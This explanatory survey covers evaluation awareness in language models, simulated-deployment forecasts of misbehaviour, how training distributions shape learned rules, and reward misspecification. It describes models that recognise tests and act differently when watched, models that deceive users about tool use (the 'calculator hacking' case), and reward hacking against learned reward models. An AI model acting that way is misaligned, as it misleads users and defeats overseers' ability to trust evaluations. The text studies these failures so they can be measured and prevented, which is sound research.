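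The largest value of t − u that any classifier could achieve also limits how misleading the test can be, because J_D(f) and J_Q(f) can differ by at most that value when scores lie between 0 and 1. The best classifier labels an input "test" whenever D gives it a higher probability than Q does, and the difference in scores is largest for a solution that scores 1 on exactly those inputs and 0 on the rest. If D and Q are identical, t − u is zero for every classifier and the expected scores are equal. An individual test result can still be lucky, as with the organisms that performed a task half the time.

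This limit is hard to apply because it refers to the best possible classifier. Even if one model cannot tell test inputs from real ones, another might.

### Measuring whether language models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that an input comes from a test rather than real use. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

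One way to measure whether models recognise tests is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to twelve models. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live product. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

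Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. In an earlier benchmark from 2025, by Needham and colleagues, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent using tools. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks used different transcripts and questions.

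How often a model calls a transcript a test depends a lot on which question it is asked. GPT-5.4 almost never gave the "test" answer for two work-like benchmarks when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but gave it about 90% of the time or more when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can consist of realistic work. It also matters which model wrote the real conversations. All the models that Li and colleagues compared judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so such a benchmark partly measures writing style.

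Asking the question may also make the model suspicious when it otherwise would not have been. AUROC partly corrects for this, because raising every transcript's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. AUROC does not help if the question raises suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

Another method is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 identified tests more often when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned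 them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%), so counting only mentions would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The best probe for each of the six models reached an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that this information affects the models' behaviour.

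### Whether recognition changes behaviour

An experimenter can tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with two Anthropic models in an environment that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%.

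The post describes itself as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. Being told about a test also differs from noticing one. The added line could also work as a hint that good conduct matters more than the score, so a model might respond to it without any concern about being watched.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a larger comparison by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones. Unexpectedly, all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

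A possible explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was measuring. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. In the second case, it presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions. These are correlations, and Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test and real situations is approximate. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer than it is.

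None of these measurements establishes an intention to deceive. Li and colleagues measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and leave open whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Even a clear change in behaviour would not establish intent. Ofria's organisms were simple programs with no concept of a test, yet they behaved differently in one because selection had kept those that happened to stop replicating when certain inputs appeared.

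A model's awareness of being tested can make a good result uninformative, whatever its cause. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published with the model), which Ivanov quotes in a forum post, describes a preliminary assessment by the testing organisation Apollo Research. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not think the tests could provide much evidence about its alignment. Of the two functions, Apollo had mostly observed a.

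### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make D and Q harder to distinguish is to build the test from real use. In 2025, OpenAI researchers Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed taking real conversations, deleting the model's last response and having a different model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, develops this method to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

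The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to that point. The unreleased model then writes the next response, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of responses that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same checks on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

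Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to see whether these simulated conversations look like tests, and measured awareness in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each conversation. They also searched the chain of thought for explicit statements about being in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone might check or grade the response.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
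|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Simulated conversations lack these features because real users wrote their prompts.

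This comparison was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had written itself. In a real forecast, an older model has written the earlier responses. Li and colleagues tested whether regenerating the end of a conversation removes traces of the original model. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, conversations begun by Claude still looked different from those begun by GPT or Gemini. This is probably a smaller problem for a developer that uses its own previous model than for someone who combines conversations from several companies.

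### How well the forecasts worked

Williams and colleagues tested their forecasting method mainly on GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the model's behaviour in real use, although the forecasts included a change they made to the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

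OpenAI's existing method used prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These prompts help find weaknesses, but OpenAI notes that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. When a fault's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the existing method.

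Simulated deployment had more trouble beating a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no more accurate on average, so the data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypothesis that it would do better. They point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those cases, and nobody knows in advance which cases they will be. The method seems to give useful warning of large changes but add noise when little has changed.

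The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real technical environments rather than in the conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

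The method's best success also involved this kind of misbehaviour, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before that model's release. However, the search was done retrospectively, and this is a single example of a fairly common fault.

### Tools, rare failures and privacy

Matching the environment is hardest when a model works with files, websites and other software. A response may depend on hundreds of tool results, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

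They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model may do better than this judge. According to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool results can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations.

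The simulation also stops after one response, so it cannot show how users would react to a new model or what they would ask it to do once they discovered its new abilities. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still needs tests designed to find rare and severe failures.

Privacy protections make the sample less representative. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Their ChatGPT sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software built on OpenAI's models. A fault that occurs mainly in those settings could be missing from both the forecast and the later check, so the two could agree and still be wrong about use as a whole.

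Outside researchers usually cannot see private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from this data were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In about 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

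Another option is to have outsiders examine the tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the research organisation Transluce in November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff would work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

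## How the frequency of inputs decides which algorithm a network learns

Two networks that train on the same range of inputs can learn different rules just because some inputs came up more often for one of them. One example is the task of computing the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others, such as 6 for 12 and 18.

*Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to calculate the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers between 1 and 1,000,000. Each network read the numbers as strings of digits and had to output the digits of their GCD, with no intermediate steps. At first, Charton drew both numbers uniformly, so every pair was equally likely.

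That does not make every answer equally likely. One number in k is a multiple of k, so both numbers are multiples of k with probability 1/k². Their GCD is then exactly k if dividing both by k leaves no common factor, which has a probability of about 6/π². Multiplying the two gives

P(GCD = k) ≈ 6 / (π²k²)

The GCD is therefore 1 for about 61% of pairs, 10 for 0.61% and 50 for 0.024%. Out of every 300,000 training pairs, about 182,000 have a GCD of 1 and about 73 have a GCD of 50.

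### A rule that reads the last digits

A network given numbers in base 10 output the correct GCD for 84.7% of new pairs of uniformly sampled integers. However, it got only 13 of the GCDs up to 100 right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. For every other GCD, it output the largest number on this list that divides both inputs. The numbers on the list are all products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10, so the last few digits of an input show whether it is divisible by them.

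For example, the GCD of 300,030 and 600,030 is 30. In base 10, both numbers end in 30, so both are multiples of 10 but not of 20 or 25, and the rule gives 10. The rule misses that both are also multiples of 3, because that depends on all the digits. In base 2, each number ends in a single zero, so the rule gives 2. In base 30, both end in zero, and the rule gives the correct answer.

The rule scores well because the numbers on the list are common answers. Their probabilities from the formula add up to 84.3%, almost exactly the measured accuracy. The best base was 420, whose prime factors are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The network using that base was right on 96.8% of uniform pairs but on only 38 of the first 100 GCDs. In base 31, the network correctly identified only 1 and 31 and scored 61.3%, about the same as a program that always answers 1.

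Bigger networks did not help. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3% with fewer than 300,000 parameters and 93.4% with 714 million. Longer training helped somewhat. A base-1000 network made no visible progress for about 100 epochs of 300,000 pairs each, then learned to recognise multiples of 3 within a few epochs, which raised the number of GCDs it predicted correctly from 13 to 22.

### Training on more small numbers

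Charton then changed how often each number appeared in training. With uniform sampling, 90% of the numbers are above 100,000, and a pair like 6 and 9 almost never comes up. Log-uniform sampling picks x uniformly between 0 and the natural logarithm of 1,000,000 and rounds e^x to the nearest whole number. This produces as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones. Every pair is still possible, but both numbers are below 10 in about 3% of pairs and below 100 in about 11%.

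The base-10 network now got 48 GCDs right instead of 13, and the base-31 network got 44 instead of 2. Both still output the largest divisor they could detect, but the base-10 network could now also detect divisibility by 3, 7 and 11, which cannot be determined from a number's last digits.

By direct calculation, log-uniform sampling makes large GCDs slightly rarer (50 is the GCD of about 0.015% of log-uniform pairs), although Charton writes that it does not affect how often each GCD occurs. The networks therefore learned more large GCDs without seeing more examples of them. Charton's explanation is that a network can memorise small cases and that this helps it with harder ones, as memorising times tables does for children, but he did not test this separately.

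In a further experiment, he also rebalanced the answers by drawing the GCD, k, from 1 to 100 with probability proportional to 1/k. This made a GCD of 50 about 16 times as common as in uniform pairs. The best networks then got 91 of the 100 GCDs right, missing only the nine primes above 53. Unlike log-uniform sampling, this step excludes some inputs, namely pairs with a GCD above 100, which make up about 0.6% of uniform pairs.

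| Training pairs | Base 10: GCDs right | Base 10: accuracy on uniform pairs | Base 420: GCDs right | Base 420: accuracy on uniform pairs | Most GCDs right in any base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 84.7% | 38 | 96.8% | 38 |
| Log-uniform numbers | 48 | 97.6% | 59 | 98.1% | 73 |
| Log-uniform numbers, rebalanced answers | 65 | 94.3% | 88 | 96.4% | 91 |

These are the best of several runs, so a typical network may do worse. None of the networks learned Euclid's algorithm, the standard method that works for all numbers by repeatedly dividing and keeping the remainder. Instead, they checked a list of divisors, and the training distribution determined which ones a network could recognise.

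### Two test sets that rank the networks differently

Charton scored every network on two test sets. One had 100,000 uniformly sampled pairs, and the other had about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. The counts of correct GCDs come from the second set. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), a later study of the same task, also uses a test set balanced by GCD.

On uniform pairs, the base-420 network that learned 38 GCDs is more accurate than the one that learned 88 (96.8% versus 96.4%). GCDs from 51 to 100 account for about 0.6% of uniform pairs, so learning them all raises accuracy less than avoiding a few mistakes on pairs with a GCD of 1. As with the program that never answers "prime", testing on a held-out sample from the same distribution would not reveal how few GCDs the first network learned. That network is slightly better for finding the GCDs of random large numbers,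 but it would be a poor choice for simplifying fractions with large common factors.

A similar problem arises when networks learn to compare two numbers. Two uniformly drawn four-digit numbers have different first digits 89% of the time, so a network that compares only the first digits would get at least 89% right. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) therefore also trains networks on a balanced distribution, with five equally common groups of number pairs based on how many leading digits are guaranteed to match.

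Balanced test sets can also mislead, because they give the most common answer no more weight than any other. A base-2 network trained on log-uniform numbers with rebalanced answers predicted 17 GCDs correctly, up from 7, but its accuracy on uniform pairs was 16.5%. Its training data included too few pairs with a GCD of 1 for it to learn that answer.

Charton also tried making all 100 answers equally common in training. The base-10 network still sorted pairs by the divisors it could recognise, but it could not distinguish a GCD of 1 from a GCD of 3, 7 or 19. Because none of these answers was now more common than the others, it predicted one almost at random, and its prediction changed from epoch to epoch. Accuracy on uniform pairs went from 81% to 6% in one epoch, while the number of correct GCDs stayed at 14. In larger bases, some of these networks reached 99 correct GCDs out of 100. But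 a base-1000 network that reached 95 was right on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, so it would fail on more than a third of uniform pairs.

### Rebalancing can also make things worse

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, tried rebalancing on a harder calculation, part of the Collatz sequence. The calculation starts with an odd number n, applies (3n + 1)/2 repeatedly until the result is even, then halves that until it is odd again. From 7, three steps up give 11, 17 and 26, and one step down gives 13. When the starting numbers are drawn uniformly, k steps up and m steps down occur with probability 1/2^(k+m), so long runs are rare.

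The networks learned the short runs first, and many never learned the long ones. Given the GCD results, the networks may have needed more examples of long runs. Charton and Narayanan tested this by making every number of upward steps from 1 to 16 equally common in training.

Networks that read numbers in an odd base scored between 25% and 89% after ordinary training, but about 1% or less after training on the rebalanced data. Most even-base networks also got worse, though a few improved slightly. A milder, log-uniform rebalancing left the even-base networks about as good as before, but the odd-base ones still failed. Charton and Narayanan suggest that odd-base networks need the natural skew to learn the task at all. The common, easy cases may help training get started. A network's failure on rare inputs does not show that training on more of them would fix it.

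### Recalling a task or inferring it from the prompt

Frequency also affects how a network uses its prompt. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. A network can do this by recalling a task from training that fits the examples, or by inferring the rule from the examples. Both methods work on familiar tasks, so only an unfamiliar task can reveal which one the network uses.

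*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) found that transformers learn to use the examples in the prompt when the training data is bursty and contains many rare classes. In bursty data, an item appears several times close together and then not for a long while. This makes sense because memorising the label of a rare item is seldom useful, but if the item has just appeared with its label, the network can read the label from the prompt. When a few classes were very common and many were rare, as with words in natural language, a single network could both memorise labels and read them from the prompt.

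In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks. In each task, the network saw inputs paired with noisy outputs from a hidden linear formula and had to predict the output for a new input. They fixed the total amount of training, so more tasks meant fewer examples of each.

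When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the networks performed like an ideal predictor that is given the training tasks and infers which one applies. They did well on those tasks but could not solve new ones. When trained on many more tasks, they could solve new ones too. For small networks, this change happened at about 2,900 tasks, and beyond that point training was much like training with an unlimited supply of tasks.

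### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why networks switch between the two strategies. In one task, networks predict the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. The paper compares the networks with an ideal memorising predictor, which assumes that the urn is one of those used in training, and an ideal generalising predictor, which assumes that it could contain any mix of balls.

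Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 30%, and the prompt shows 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the second urn and gives a 30% chance of red. The generalising predictor relies mostly on the count and gives about 60%. If the balls came from a new urn, the generalising predictor is probably much closer to the true proportion.

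Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictions. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training. ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data on average, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs, then raised the compressed sizes to the power β. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs.

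Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the simpler generalising predictor. As N grows, the memorising predictor's better fit counts for more, and the network can eventually switch to it. Adding tasks delays this switch because the memorising predictor has more to store, which raises ΔK, and because with many tasks the two predictors give similar answers, which lowers ΔL. The training needed to reach the switch grows faster than the ratio of ΔK to ΔL. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK alone would make the switch take four times as much training.

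The formula matched the networks' outputs closely. On linear regression, it accounted for about 97% of the variation on average. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks where two predictors describe nearly all of a network's behaviour, and tested the formula only on the kind of sequences used in training. They also say the link between compressed size and complexity for a transformer is a crucial limitation.

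Raventós and colleagues reported that when there are many tasks, longer training only brings the network closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even then. In their model, the switch from generalising to memorising can take arbitrarily long if the two predictors are similar enough.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives some evidence of a real limit. Its networks learned to predict sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends on the current one. With more than about 256 chains in training, the networks could memorise only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggests that with more than about 5,000, they would memorise none. The extrapolation is long, so the result does not settle the disagreement.

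More variety in training can also reduce accuracy on the training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) spread 1.2 million prompts over 24 to 192 tasks and compared two kinds of learner. Adding tasks improved both learners on new tasks, but it made the kernel learner, which works with fixed features of the data, less accurate on the training tasks. The learner that could form its own features mostly improved without this loss.

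### Do these results apply to large language models?

These results may not carry over to language models. Researchers know the exact distribution of inputs in these experiments, but nobody can count the tasks in a huge collection of web text. A language model can also write out intermediate steps or run a program, which Charton's networks could not do.

The small experiments also gave conflicting results about the effects of network size and architecture. Charton found that size made hardly any difference, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. Charton got similar results from recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, but Chan and colleagues could not get recurrent networks to learn from the prompt.

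Language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that this will make them sensitive to how probable the right answer is as text, even in tasks such as forming an acronym, where that probability should not matter. This argument does not depend on the size of the model.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested 17 released language models on a task where copying an example and applying a rule give different answers. The prompt defines made-up word endings: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives examples, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

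Six models clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model applied the rule.

SmolLM2-1.7B gave the copied answer 82% of the probability it assigned to the two answers. Yang and colleagues then continued training the model, replacing 3% of its training text with synthetic documents that define endings and then use them. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share was close to zero. The model's loss on general text changed by less than 0.001, so anyone tracking only that loss would have missed the shift in answers.

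This is strong evidence that a small change in the mix of training text can change how a real language model uses its prompt. But training on a billion tokens that included natural passages where a term is defined and later used did not have this effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model needs practice answering questions from definitions in the prompt, and that reading definitions is not enough.

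The models also learned only a narrow skill. Yang and colleagues trained five larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of synthetic documents. All five did very well on the word endings but did not reliably improve on other tasks that involve combining rules, and two got worse at one of those tasks. In a separate experiment, they trained SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises adapted from real documents. Each exercise defines something and asks a question about it. This training raised the model's accuracy at sorting questions into categories with made-up names by 17.6 percentage points but did not improve its performance on the word endings.

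## Reward functions that hold only where they were checked

In reinforcement learning, the scorer is often a reward function that someone chose after checking it on a limited sample of behaviour. This makes the reward function a candidate too. An engineer might write one by hand and watch what a robot does with it on a few maps. A developer of language models usually fits a reward model, a neural network that predicts human judgements, to people's opinions of some responses. In both cases, an agent then searches for behaviour that scores highly, and the search can lead to behaviour that was rare or absent when people checked the reward. (An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which a later section covers.)

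### A robot that has never seen lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. Her reward function encourages the robot to arrive quickly and stay off the grass. None of her maps contains lava, so she never considers what reward it should have. When the deployed robot encounters lava, the reward for crossing it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

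Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. A reward that heavily penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so her choice gives no reason to rule it out.

To state this as a rule, describe each route by its features φ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and let the reward be a weighted sum w·φ. Alice writes the weights w̃, while the weights that capture her real goal are w*. The main assumption is that she is more likely to write w̃ if it leads to good behaviour on her training map M, judged by w*:

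P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(k · w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average features of the robot's routes on M when it follows w̃, and k measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) · exp(k · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards Alice could have written. With no lava on the map, no route crosses any, so the lava weight affects neither the exponential term nor Z. Seeing Alice's reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

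A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still take risks. Suppose each step is worth −1 and a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes eight steps. On average the lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route (−4 against −8). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward weights in a sample of plausible ones. The direct route is then worth −14, so the robot takes the detour. One limitation they point out is that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

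The experiments used simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used the inference drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical readings for each cell. The task was harder when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. All the rewards were simple weighted sums, and the inference requires solving many planning problems, so these results are weak evidence about larger systems.

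A designer can also supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments, which the method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) then combines. The approach reduced the work for designers and improved the robot's performance, but it still cannot determine the weight of a feature that appears in none of the environments.

### An average error of 0.001

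With learned rewards, the dangerous behaviour is often present in the data but rare. Suppose a language model answers a question with response A 99.9% of the time and response B 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. A reward model fitted to these responses correctly gives A a reward of 0.5 but gives B a reward of 1. Its average error is only 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. But a language model trained to maximise the learned reward will always answer B, and its true reward will be 0.5 below the best attainable.

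To see what a low average error does guarantee, let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned reward and D the distribution of responses in the data. The training error is the average of |r̂ − r| over D. A policy, π, is an agent's way of choosing responses, and r(π) is its average true reward. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one that maximises r̂, the regret of π̂ is

r(π*) − r(π̂) = [r(π*) − r̂(π*)] + [r̂(π*) − r̂(π̂)] + [r̂(π̂) − r(π̂)]

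The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy scores higher than π̂ under r̂. So the regret is at most the reward model's average error on the best policy's responses plus its average error on the trained policy's responses. The training error is a different quantity because it concerns responses drawn from D.

Coverage links the training error to the error under π. Let C be the largest value of π(y)/D(y) over all responses y, which measures how much π overuses any response compared with the data. The error under π is at most C times the training error. For a policy that always answers B, C is 1/0.001 = 1,000, so a training error of 0.001 guarantees only that the error under π is at most 1. If half the data had been B, C would be 2 for either policy, and the same training error would limit the regret to 0.004.

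Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a theorem of this kind for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model so that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + e^(−(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)))). Training then looks for the policy that maximises

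r̂(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the language model before this training. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses from π. It measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving.

The theorem bounds the regret, including the penalty, by a constant times C·√ε, where ε is the reward model's average squared error on responses from π₀. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the trained policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β, so C only has to cover policies within that distance.

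Song and colleagues contrast this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO applies its penalty only to responses in the data. They construct a DPO policy that fits the data well but gives some probability to a response π₀ never produces. To rule this out, the data must cover every policy training could produce. They also tried adding a KL penalty calculated on the model's own new responses, which requires no new human judgements. On a summarisation task, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for a small model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a model twice that size.

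### What staying close to the starting model repairs

The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r̂(y)/β). The two-response example then works out as follows:

| Penalty β | Share of B | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.494 |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.435 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.022 |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but it applies whether or not the rewards are correct. If B had deserved a reward of 1, the same penalty of 0.2 would have kept an excellent answer at 1.2%.

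KL divergence can also stay small when a policy gives an answer far more often than π₀ does. A policy that always answers B uses it 1,000 times as often as π₀, but its KL divergence from π₀ is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Song and colleagues note that C can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is bounded.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend another measure, the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y))² over responses from π₀, minus 1. For the policy that always answers B, it is 999. A standard inequality shows why this measure is useful:

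(average error under π) − (average error under π₀) ≤ √χ² · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error under π₀. In the example, √999 is 31.6 and σ is 0.0316. Their product is 0.999, exactly the amount by which the error rises.

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The base policy is normal human driving, under which the two are correlated. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

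Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising a proxy minus a χ² penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. This factor shrinks slowly as the proxy improves, from 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.44 at 0.9. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states the agent visits as well as its actions. This gave higher true reward than penalising actions alone in all their test environments, which included traffic control, blood glucose regulation and RLHF.

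A reward model can have a low average error and still correlate poorly with the true reward. The one in the two-response example has an average error of 0.001, but its correlation with the true reward is −1 because it ranks the only two responses in the wrong order. Calculating the correlation would reveal the mistake if the sample included B.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case where a KL penalty offers almost no protection against errors in the reward. Suppose one response in a trillion has a reward that is too high by a million. A policy that produces it once in 100,000 responses gains 10 in average reward, for a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. Its other responses need not improve. This works when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough to make up for their size. In their model, true quality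 has no upper limit, and if the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward input they found in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But they think real errors are probably not independent of quality, so the favourable theorem may not apply. Limiting the size of the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, but a reward between 0 and 1 can still mislead, as in the two-response example.

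### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained model?

Developers want to know whether a reward model is good before they train with it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its benchmark takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. A training run using such a model took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours.

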